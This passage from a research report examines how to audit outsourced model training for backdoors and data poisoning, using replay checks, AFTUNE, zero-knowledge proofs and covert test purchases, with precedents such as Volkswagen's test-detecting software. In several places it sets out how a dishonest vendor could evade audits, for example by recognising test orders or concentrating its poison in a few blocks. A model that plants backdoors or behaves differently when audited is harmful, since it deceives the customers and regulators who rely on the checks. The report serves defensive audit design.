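AFTUNE relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The chip signs a statement of which program is running there, so a customer can confirm remotely that it is the agreed program. Training the whole model there is impractical. The protected memory in Jin's tests held 16 gigabytes, too little for a large language model, and a small image model took about 31 times as long to train there as on a GPU.

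AFTUNE therefore leaves training on the GPUs and checks small blocks of it afterwards. A block might cover 4 neighbouring layers over 8 training steps. The vendor stores the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with the weights at its start and end, and sends the customer fingerprints of this data. When the customer picks a block, the protected program loads it, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results match the stored ones, so the weights never leave the vendor's machines.

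The vendor makes the fingerprints itself, so a check of one block assumes that the block's inputs are right. Those inputs are the outputs of neighbouring blocks, which the customer could also have picked to check. This chain of inputs ends at two things that the vendor can't adjust for a particular customer: the customer's own data, and a fingerprint of the base model that the vendor must publish before any contract.

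The table gives the costs of fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
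| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Storage may be the bigger obstacle. A job with 100,000 examples would need about 7 terabytes at the rate for Llama with blocks of 4 × 8. These figures were measured with a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight, the extra training time for Llama at that block size rose from 21 to 33 percent. With LoRA fine-tuning, the extra time was 13 to 17 percent on the two models.

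Jin and colleagues calculated a customer's chance of catching cheating, using the same formula as for steps and assuming that the vendor concentrates its tampering in as few blocks as possible. For Llama with blocks of 4 × 8, a customer who checks 5 percent of the blocks has an 87 percent chance of catching a vendor that skipped a quarter of the steps. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, a customer who checks 20 percent of the blocks has only a 36 percent chance of catching the vendor. If the vendor altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, a customer who checks half the blocks has a 50 percent chance of catching it.

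The paper gives a far better figure for poisoning, 98 percent, if the customer checks only a tenth of the blocks that read in the data. That figure is hard to reproduce. The paper's default set-up has 16 of these blocks, and a vendor could put all the poison into two of them. Checking two blocks at random would then find at least one poisoned block 24 percent of the time. If the vendor spread the poison through the shuffled data, every block would contain some, and checking any one of them would find it. A cautious authority should assume 24 percent or check all 16 blocks.

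The protected processor rounds differently from the GPU, so AFTUNE has to accept small mismatches. In Jin's tests, the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor were far larger than the rounding errors in training. AFTUNE can also check individual answers from the finished model, which guards against a vendor that trains honestly and then serves a different model. For these checks, the common 16-bit number format allowed mismatches large enough to hide an attack, so the group recommends at least 32 bits.

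All of this depends on the protected hardware. Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on it, and they accept that their guarantees would fail if someone broke into it.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Suppose a vendor claims that two n × n matrices A and B multiply to give C. Multiplying them again takes about n³ multiplications. The auditor can instead draw a list r of random zeros and ones and compare

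A(Br) with Cr,

which takes about 3n². If C is wrong, the two sides differ for at least half of all possible lists, so a wrong answer survives eight random lists at most once in 256 times. For matrices with 4,096 rows, Xia's group found this test 3.7 times as fast as an exact recomputation in the same number format.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides the matrices. The vendor proves that it carried out a calculation correctly on committed data, and the customer learns nothing else about the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how current systems do this. The vendor rewrites the training step as equations over whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime, and commits to every intermediate value. For the matrix products, it uses a procedure called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions,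 each halving what is left to check. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the vendor proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

Such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds to check but is hard to produce, because the vendor has to account for every intermediate number using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, though the software processes only one layer at a time.

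The first proofs of training covered far simpler models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) used logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, and the data-dependent part of the work still took the vendor close to an hour. *Kaizen*, a 2024 system for deep networks, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier called VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the Szeged CIFAR-10 order, with 500 steps per pass and 100 passes, would take about 17 months, not counting adversarial training.

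According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, *VeriLoRA* (2025) takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each LoRA step on language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and proving a job of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final check in under 0.2 seconds, but Xia and colleagues could find no model size for these figures, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

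Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier protocols prove every iteration, so the work grows with the length of the training run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, adds that training is harder to prove than a single answer because each step depends on the last and many choices are random.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving only a model's test scores. The vendor commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the vendor proves how the committed model scores on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not cover how the vendor trained the model, so a poisoned model with good scores would pass. The method could still help an authority that sees only a model's answers, because the vendor could not switch to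 a clean model for the authority's questions without breaking the commitment.

### What each check asks of the vendor

| | Test purchase | ReplayAudit | AFTUNE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's part | Fills an ordinary order | Seals a record and opens parts of it | Stores block data and runs protected hardware | Produces the proof |
| What the auditor sees | The model or its answers | Checkpoints, batches and logs | A verdict on each block | The proof |
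| Main cost | About 100 training runs or more for the reference pool | 13–50% slower training (7B model), plus the reruns | 11–36% slower training (8B and 14B models), plus storage | About 1,000 times the work of each step |
| What a pass supports | The model behaves like honestly trained ones | The checked steps match the record | The checked blocks match the record, within rounding | The vendor carried out every step covered by the proof |
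| What it relies on | The authority's reference pool and its cover | Matching hardware, and choices the vendor can't predict | The maker of the protected chip | The cryptography and a complete set of equations |

The authority pays for a reference pool, while the vendor pays for most of the record-keeping and will probably pass that cost on to its customers. Rerunning part of the training can cost the authority little. If the vendor of a CIFAR-10 classifier saved a checkpoint after every pass, the authority could rerun one randomly chosen pass for a hundredth of the cost of training one model. This would expose fruit added throughout the run.

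The vendor can refuse to share its record, however, or keep none. It also knows that somebody may check. This does no harm within a sealed run, because the vendor can't predict which steps the auditor will choose. But the vendor can choose which jobs to tamper with. It could keep honest records for banks and government departments, which are likely to ask for them, and poison the orders of small customers that never do.

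### Asking for the record of a covert order

A test purchase can close this gap if the vendor has to seal a record of every job and deliver the seal with the model. The authority places an order without revealing who it is, keeps the seal, and later asks the vendor to open the record at randomly chosen steps. The vendor had to seal the record before it knew that anyone would check it. If every customer has the right to ask, the request doesn't reveal that the customer is the authority.

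The authority should first confirm that the record belongs to the model it received. A vendor could train twice, once honestly to produce the record and once with fruit to produce the model it delivers. ReplayAudit's seal includes a fingerprint of the final weights, so an authority that has the weights can calculate their fingerprint and compare it with the one in the seal. If the vendor keeps the weights, the authority needs something like AFTUNE's checks on individual answers.

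Records would also reduce the number of purchases. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, the distance test needs about 160 purchases to expose a vendor that poisons one job in ten, mostly because honest vendors also get positive results. An exact rerun should almost never fail an honest vendor, provided the authority has matched its hardware and software, so one confirmed mismatch would be enough to start an investigation. If the rerun caught 90 percent of poisoned jobs, the chance of at least one catch in n purchases would be

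1 − (1 − 0.1 · 0.9)ⁿ,

which reaches about 80 percent at n = 17. If the vendor tampered so sparingly that the rerun caught only 41 percent of poisoned jobs, the authority would need 39.

The distance test is still useful when a vendor alters the weights in a single step. Ten checks out of 200 would probably miss the alteration, but the alteration might change the finished model's behaviour enough to exceed the threshold. The authority could then rerun the whole record instead of a sample to find out whether the vendor had stopped early, used the wrong step size or added examples of its own, which the authority can't tell from the distance alone. If the order specified the seed, the authority could also check that the first sealed state came from it.

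## Keeping the purchase secret, and the power to make it

A vendor that recognises the authority behind an order can train the model as ordered. The authority will then find nothing wrong with the delivered model, even with a better distance measure or a larger reference pool. The audit works only if the vendor treats the authority like an ordinary customer, preferably one it would want to cheat.

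### Platforms that answer auditors differently

Audits of models already in use have a similar problem. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a regulator that checks whether a platform treats two groups of people equally. If the platform decides on loan applications, the regulator sends it a set of applications and calculates

μ = Pr(approved | group 1) − Pr(approved | group 2).

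Regulators currently have to notify platforms before such an audit, according to the paper. A platform can therefore adjust its answers to the regulator until μ is zero and go on treating its users as before. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two disputes involving Meta, neither of which proves that the company meant to deceive anyone. One was over inconsistent data Meta gave to scientists, and the other was over differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study.

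A regulator can protect itself if it knows roughly what honest answers look like. The paper represents this knowledge as a set of models the regulator would expect to see. Its first theorem is that the knowledge is useless if the platform has it too. As long as at least one expected model is fair, the platform can give that model's answers and appear both fair and honest.

The regulator could instead collect its own labelled cases, keep them private and count the platform's mistakes. Suppose it has 500 applications from each group. The platform's real model approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and 15 percent of its decisions are wrong. To hide the gap, the platform has to change at least 100 of the 1,000 answers, which could raise its error rate to 25 percent. The regulator would notice this if it tolerated an error rate of up to 20 percent, but not if it tolerated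 30 percent.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. By changing its answers, a platform could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups. The researchers then gave the regulator up to 5,000 labelled cases and based its limit on the best accuracy they had achieved on each task. For smiles, the difference that a platform could hide without exceeding the limit shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models all have similar accuracy and the regulator can set a tight limit. In the other three experiments, the platform could still hide some of the difference.

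A vendor filling a test purchase can evade the audit more easily than these platforms can, because it only has to do its job properly, whereas a platform has to give false answers that the regulator may catch as errors. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) treats it as an open question whether practical audits of deployed models can resist manipulation. Nothing in the model delivered for a test purchase would reveal that the vendor had recognised the buyer, so the authority has to rely on its cover.

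### Orders that give the buyer away

The best results in the Szeged experiments came from well-known public photographs, mostly with adversarial training. Few paying customers would place such an order, because anyone can download the CIFAR-10 photographs and good classifiers for them are free. A vendor that recognised the files would probably assume the buyer was a student, a researcher or an auditor, and would gain little by planting a backdoor in a model for any of them.

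The cost of a poor cover can be added to the earlier formula for the rate of positive results. Suppose the vendor recognises a share c of the authority's orders and fills those honestly. It poisons a share p of the rest, and F is the audit's false positive rate. Then

rate of positive results = F + (1 − c)pJ.

If the vendor recognises half the orders, the effect is the same as halving J. A CIFAR-10 order with a J of 0.86 would then be no more useful than one with a J of 0.43, the test images' J on photographs of dogs. The authority would do better using dog photographs only if the share of orders that went unrecognised was more than twice as high as with CIFAR-10.

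For any given task, c is likely to be near 0 or 1, because a vendor that can recognise a dataset once can recognise it every time. In that case, buying more models would not help.

The authority could avoid public datasets by taking its own photographs of something a company might plausibly want to classify, such as machine parts. It also needs a reason for ordering adversarial training. A maker of door locks that recognise faces would have one, because people may try to fool the locks. Somebody might also pay to have the model in such a lock poisoned. But faces were among the hardest data to audit, with a best J of 0.71, although Berta and colleagues tried them only with ordinary training.

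A dishonest vendor may not tamper with even a plausible order if it isn't worth attacking. The cover company therefore needs a product, a website and customers of its own, and the vendor has to believe that the company will use the model. Even then, an invented company cannot stand in for a victim that the vendor has chosen by name. A vendor paid to let a stranger into a particular building, for example, will poison the model for that building's locks and leave other orders alone.

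For such cases, the authority could ask a real customer to cooperate. A bank or lock maker could place its usual order, then give the authority the delivered model, the data and the recipe. The authority would not have to invent an identity, but it would need a new reference pool for each customer's order and could not choose the data to suit the test.

### Repeat orders, accounts and payments

The authority can reuse a reference pool only while the task stays secret, and every purchase risks exposing the task because the vendor receives the data and the recipe. If ten supposedly unrelated companies send the same photographs, the vendor can find out by comparing the files.

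A new task for every purchase would avoid the problem, but ten purchases with ten separate pools would cost as much as 1,160 ordinary training runs, compared with 152 for a single pool. It would be cheaper to collect a large set of photographs and send each vendor a different random selection. The authority would then train its clean reference models on different selections as well, so that their spread included this extra variation. This would probably widen the spread and lower J, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. A vendor could also notice photographs that appeared in two selections.

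The account can give the buyer away too. A customer who opens an account, orders one model and never returns is unusual, especially if the order is large. If the vendor keeps the weights and only answers queries, it also sees those queries. Random noise or pictures of fruit would look odd coming from a lock maker, so the authority should mix them with photographs a lock maker would normally send. If the authority can download the weights, it can run its tests in private.

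The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (June 2024) told the European Commission that Dutch authorities could not use their legal power to buy covertly online. EU rules require banks to send correct information about the payer with a payment. They made no exception for regulators, so the seller could see who was buying. The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' bank accounts and hired buyers, but none seemed to be a lasting solution. Commission officials had suggested fake passports or identity cards, but the ministry considered these neither proportionate nor feasible and wanted the payment rules changed instead. Those rules exist to prevent money laundering, as a letter in reply on berthub.eu explains, so an exception would have to be narrow.

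### The people who have to know

Berta and colleagues expect the authority to buy through subcontractors. A real company has its own bank account and trading history, which makes it a better cover than an invented one. But a company that often buys for the authority may become known for it, and public records of government contracts could reveal the connection.

The group insists that subcontractors know what they are taking part in. This is fair to them, since they put their own relationship with the vendor at risk and may later have to give evidence, but it also means that more people know the secret. The authority can limit what each subcontractor could reveal by giving it only one task and telling it nothing about the reference pool or the other purchases.

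The public announcement that the group recommends need not expose any particular order if it leaves out the task, the timing and the buyers' names. The announcement deters vendors and lets the public know that a regulator is using deception.

Data-protection law applies even though nobody will ever use the model. Photographs of machine parts raise few difficulties, but to order a face recogniser, the authority would have to send pictures of real people to a company it has reason to distrust. It could use pictures of volunteers who agree to this, or artificial faces, although a vendor might recognise artificial faces and become suspicious.

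### Who may buy under a cover identity

*Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) requires member states to let their consumer authorities buy goods or services "as test purchases, where necessary, under a cover identity", and inspect, disassemble or test what they buy. Each country chooses the national bodies that enforce consumer law, and may divide these powers among several bodies or require a court's permission to use them.

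The regulation covers services, but it protects consumers, whom it defines as people acting outside their trade or profession. A company ordering a classifier for its locks is not a consumer. The regulation also applies only to cross-border breaches of the laws listed in its annex. These include the rules on unfair commercial practices and on digital services, but not the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A consumer authority would have a stronger case for applying the regulation to a vendor that also sells training to private individuals.

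National rules differ in detail. *Article L512-16 of the French Consumer Code* lets authorised agents use an assumed identity to monitor goods and services sold online. Finland's proposed rules allowed a cover identity only if the seller would otherwise discover the test, according to Hannes Snellman's *Broader powers for consumer authorities*. Sweden's proposal was somewhat less strict.

EU product law suits business customers better because *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) counts professional users as end users. The regulation lets national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. *Article 74* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, extends these powers to every AI system that the act covers and lets authorities take samples remotely.

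It is less clear that they extend to a company that trains models to order. The amended act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers of AI systems and of general-purpose models. A ten-class image classifier is not a general-purpose model, and a vendor could argue that a file of weights is only a component of an AI system. The 2019 regulation's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who has a product made and sells it under their own name. If a lock maker puts the vendor's model into its locks, that definition suggests the lock maker is the manufacturer.

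The authority also needs a rule that the vendor may have broken. The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, and a classifier of horses and trucks is unlikely to be one. Adding fruit to its "horse" class would break the contract but perhaps not the act. The authority might therefore have to commission a model for a regulated use, such as some kinds of face recognition. The requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

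The European Commission's AI Office now has the same sampling powers for the systems it supervises, under *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu). If it finds a breach, it can reclaim the full cost of its investigation from the company. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office's remit includes systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The remit also includes some systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model. This could affect companies that fine-tune their own language models for customers, although it is unclear whether a model made to one customer's order would count.

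A law on the security of digital products may fit better, since a backdoor is a security flaw. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply the 2019 regulation to products with digital elements, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. It is again uncertain whether a custom-made model is such a product.

The UK's 2008 regulations on misleading marketing to businesses included a provision, *Power to make test purchases*, that allowed enforcement authorities to buy a product, or sign an agreement to obtain one, to check compliance. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 later brought powers of this kind together in one schedule. Because the 2008 regulations concern advertising, an authority relying on them would have to show that the vendor had advertised something other than what it delivered. The Financial Conduct Authority also uses mystery shoppers, but because it supervises financial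 firms, it could more easily examine a bank's use of a loan classifier than the company that trained it.

All these powers were written for purchases in general. Berta and colleagues call mystery shopping in this setting "somewhat unusual" and present it as a proposal for authorities, not as an existing practice.

### Contesting a secret test

After a positive result, the authority can identify itself and use its powers under both EU regulations to enter business premises and demand documents. Providers of high-risk AI systems must also give it access to their training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, their source code. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority that orders a product off the market must state the "exact grounds" and, except in urgent cases, must first give the company at least ten working days to respond.

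A vendor can hardly respond if it is told only that its model scored 21 against a threshold of 15. It would want to see the reference models, the test images and the authority's error rates. Disclosing everything to the accused vendor would do little further harm to the secrecy of the task, because the vendor already has the data and the recipe, and it learns from the accusation that the order was a test. The main danger is that the details reach other vendors. A duty of confidentiality during the proceedings would reduce that danger, but if the details still leak, the authority has to train a new pool of reference models.

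An independent laboratory could examine the evidence without passing it on. It could train a few new clean models from the disputed order, measure their distances and report whether the vendor's model still stands out. The 2019 regulation allows the Commission to designate public laboratories as testing facilities, but they may work only for public bodies, so a court or the authority would have to request the test. The vendor might reasonably want its own expert too.

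The strongest evidence may not depend on the reference pool. If the delivered model labels 90 of 100 new pictures of fruit as "horse", the authority can show those pictures to the vendor, which can run its own copy of the model on them. The vendor might then claim that the customer's data already contained fruit labeled "horse", or that the authority altered the model after delivery. To answer these claims, the authority could deposit a fingerprint of the data with a neutral party before placing the order, and a fingerprint of the weights as soon as they arrive.

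Until a case reaches that stage, the public has to trust the authority to build the pool competently, set the threshold before seeing the vendor's model and choose vendors fairly. It also has to trust the subcontractor to pass on the order unchanged. To make its work easier to check, the authority could seal a fingerprint of its threshold and test plan before each purchase. After retiring a task, it could publish the data, the reference models and the results, including the purchases that found nothing. Outside researchers could then repeat the whole test and measure how often it would have flagged an honest vendor.

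## Covert testing in other industries

Mystery shopping for trained models is still a proposal, but investigators have run covert tests on laboratories, certifiers, car makers and banks. Their lessons for model audits depend largely on whether the tester knew the correct result in advance and whether the tested party could recognise the test.

### Laboratory samples, declared and disguised

Laboratories that analyse blood, urine or paint take regular proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples and compares their results with an accepted range. Some tests are declared, so the laboratory knows that the sample is a test but not what it contains. Others are blind, with the sample disguised as ordinary work. Blind tests are the closest parallel to a test purchase, because the tester knows the correct result and the laboratory believes the sample came from a customer.

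Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared declared and blind testing. They sent samples from up to 72 batches of blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories, both as declared tests and disguised as specimens from patients. US rules accept a result within 4 micrograms per decilitre of the target or within 10 percent of it, whichever is greater. The laboratories missed the accepted range in 4.5 percent of the declared tests and 17.7 percent of the blind ones.

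In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on declared and blind tests, compared with about one expected by chance. Seven passed the declared tests but scored below the 80 percent pass mark on the blind ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60 percent of laboratories make a special effort with declared samples, although most of the differences were too small to matter clinically.

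Special effort on a declared sample is not necessarily dishonest. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some laboratories analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, but would analyse a customer's sample only once. There is also anecdotal evidence that some first stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments. Averaging could explain much of the gap. If a laboratory's errors follow a bell curve around the true value and 17.7 percent of its single measurements fall outside the accepted range, only about 6 percent of two-measurement averages would.

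A vendor that knew about an audit could do something similar even if it had no plan to insert a backdoor. It could give the order to its best engineer, or train three models and deliver the best one. A declared audit would then miss training that was cut short and careless mistakes, as well as deliberate tampering.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap among laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a pilot study in which 12 clients of these laboratories slipped test samples into their ordinary shipments over three rounds. The samples came from the same batches as those in a recent declared round, which all the laboratories had passed. However, 29 of the blind results, about 11 percent, were outside the acceptable range from that declared round.

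This is weaker evidence of special treatment than the blood study. Each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type, and for each type three or four of the ten laboratories produced all the blind failures. A laboratory that made occasional mistakes could have passed the declared round by luck. Some of the most extreme blind results were reporting errors rather than bad measurements. EPA still considered them relevant because a client would have acted on the figure it received. Similarly, a vendor can train a good model and send the wrong file. A test purchase can reveal that mistake, but rerunning the training steps alone would not.

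EPA's programme calculated its accepted range from results in the declared round, but the same laboratories' results varied more in the blind rounds. An authority that trains the clean models in its reference pool with great care could similarly underestimate how much honest vendors' models vary. If vendors' everyday runs differ more than the authority's, some honest vendors will exceed the threshold.

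Using real customers as cover also cost the pilot study money. Many potential clients were small organisations that sent few samples or could not spare the resources to take part, so the study paid for their analyses and gave some of them sample containers and wipes. An authority that asks real customers to place its orders should expect to pay for the model training, which costs far more than analysing a paint chip.

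A blind test is fair only if it covers work the laboratory claims to do. For *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent declared and blind urine samples to 50 commercial laboratories. Some contained drugs at concentrations typical of casual use, and others contained none. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the blind samples, but the researchers had considerable trouble running the blind tests and comparing them with the declared ones.

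An earlier study, *Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine* (1987), suggests that some research of this kind had judged laboratories unfairly by using concentrations below those their methods were designed to detect. Laboratories did well on samples at concentrations they offered to test for. They all took part in monthly proficiency tests, so they may have been better than most. Still, the same objection applies to a test purchase when the authority's reference models follow a recipe the vendor never agreed to use.

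### How test samples give themselves away

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has tested its own analysts with fake cases since 2015. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares the evidence and knows the expected answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports 901 completed cases, all with satisfactory results. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knowingly checked a colleague's work without seeing the colleague's conclusions. The other 861 were meant to pass as real cases, but analysts recognised 51 of them as tests.

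| Section | Completed cases | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Laboratory staff recognised the tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together, and two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical spectra. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

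The quality staff improved the disguise as they learned what had gone wrong. They wrote with their non-dominant hands, gave similar drug samples to analysts who sat apart, and replaced purchased drug standards with real street drugs that the police were about to destroy. Police officers let the staff submit requests in the officers' names. The staff told each officer about the fake case so that he would not expose it by denying knowledge of it if an analyst called.

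An authority could copy much of this. Consecutive case numbers are like several orders from new accounts opened in the same week, and purchased drug standards are like a public dataset that no real customer would pay to have a model trained on. Before designing a cover, the authority should study how large ordinary orders are, how customers word them, what mistakes customers make in preparing data and how often they ask for support.

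However, the authority could not easily measure how well its cover worked. Houston gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test, charges them one dollar for a wrong guess, and asks for their reasons, but a dishonest vendor that recognised a test purchase would say nothing. The authority could rehearse with a cooperative training company by placing its planned orders among the company's real ones and paying the staff to pick them out. This would give some idea of the share of orders a vendor might recognise, though a vendor with something to hide would probably look harder.

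The Houston programme also shows that a tester can be wrong about the correct answer. Hundl and colleagues attribute all the unexpected results to how the samples were prepared. In one case, the quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst rightly reported both drugs. In a test purchase, the equivalent mistake would be a fault in the reference pool that makes an honest vendor look guilty.

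A perfect record also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called the comparison inconclusive for 31 percent of pairs from the same gun and 74 percent of pairs from different guns. The laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory if the evidence was too poor to support a firmer conclusion, and it had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult.

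The Szeged audit has no such middle category, since it classifies every model as clean or poisoned. An authority could add one for scores close to the threshold and buy again whenever a score fell into it. It would then have to publish how often it reached no verdict, because an auditor can keep its error rate low by not ruling on difficult cases.

### Fictitious products and the Energy Star label

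Covert tests can also target organisations that certify products. The US government's Energy Star label marks products that use less energy than similar ones. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test of the certification process by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators invented four manufacturers and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist, so they knew the programme should reject every application.

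The programme certified 15 of the products, rejected 2 and had not responded about the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also certified a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner that the manufacturer's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster attached. Officials questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than any rival, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

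Most of the certified products had needed no independent check.

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme required an independent check | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Programme required no independent check | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The two rejections came from checks that officials carried out. For example, GAO claimed that a trade body had tested its ventilating fan, but officials asked the trade body and learned that it had not. The air cleaner also needed an outside laboratory's approval, but officials accepted the manufacturer's claim without checking it.

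GAO's investigation showed that someone with false data could get the Energy Star label, and even one success would have been enough to show this. The first row of the table has only four products, too few to show how reliable independent checks are in general. GAO also chose the products deliberately, so 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many real Energy Star products make false claims. The investigation did not cover the tests that the programme ran on products already in shops.

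Each of the four fictitious companies had a cheap cover consisting of a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme called or visited them. Two received enquiries from real businesses that wanted to buy their products. This is encouraging for test purchases, but a vendor that fears exposure has more reason to investigate a company than an official processing applications does.

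The GAO method would apply most directly to anyone who certifies trained models. If customers came to rely on an outside auditor's approval, the authority could train models with fruit in their "horse" class and submit them under cover identities. Because the authority would know these models were poisoned, it could count how often the auditor noticed. It should submit some clean models too, because an auditor that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

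### Cars that recognised the test

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test because the test always followed the same procedure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's notice to the company, which lists steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure among the signals the software used. In a laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. The regulator knew the legal limit and measured the exhaust accurately, but only for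 a way of driving that occurred in the test and nowhere else.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the work. On the road, the signals read by the cars' software no longer matched the official test, so the software left the emissions controls turned down. When EPA issued its notice in September 2015, the California Air Resources Board said in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that it still had to investigate the extent of the cheating.

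The same month, EPA told manufacturers that it would add further checks for such software to its tests, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. The European Union later added an on-road test to its approval process for new models. At first it let cars exceed the laboratory limit by a fixed factor in this test, partly because portable instruments are less precise and road conditions vary.

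A vendor could automate the same trick if every authority ordered the same CIFAR-10 classifier. A few lines of code could recognise the files and switch off the poisoning, without most of the vendor's staff knowing.

Road tests of car emissions are harder to copy for machine-learning vendors. A car maker installs the same software in every car of a given model, so a regulator can learn about thousands of cars by borrowing one from its owner. A vendor that trains a separate model for each customer can plant a backdoor in only some of them, so the nearest equivalent is to examine real customers' models. Even then, an auditor does not know which pictures would activate a backdoor, whereas an engineer testing emissions knows which gas to measure.

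### Paired testers

People often can't tell when a lender has discriminated against them. A Black customer who is told she can borrow $150,000, for example, doesn't know what the bank would have offered someone else. In a paired test, two people with closely matched incomes, debts and credit histories visit the bank separately and make the same request. They differ in the characteristic under test, such as race, and each records what the bank's staff told them. Because the two offers should be alike, whoever runs the test can look for unequal treatment without knowing what the correct offer would be.

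The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, first used mystery shoppers in a case against BancorpSouth Bank in June 2016. According to Mattila's *CFPB Continues Use of ‘Mystery Shoppers’*, the bureau used them to support an allegation of discrimination in mortgage lending that it brought jointly with the Department of Justice. The agencies alleged that bank staff had treated some Black testers worse than white testers with similar credit qualifications.

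A loan officer is unlikely to recognise a mystery shopper, because asking about a mortgage is ordinary and takes only a conversation. Molly Calkins, a lawyer quoted by Mattila, advised lenders in 2017 to treat every customer as a possible investigator. She said they might never hear about many of the tests, because the bureau can close an investigation without public action. An authority would want to create this kind of uncertainty among vendors, and the bureau created it among lenders with few published cases.

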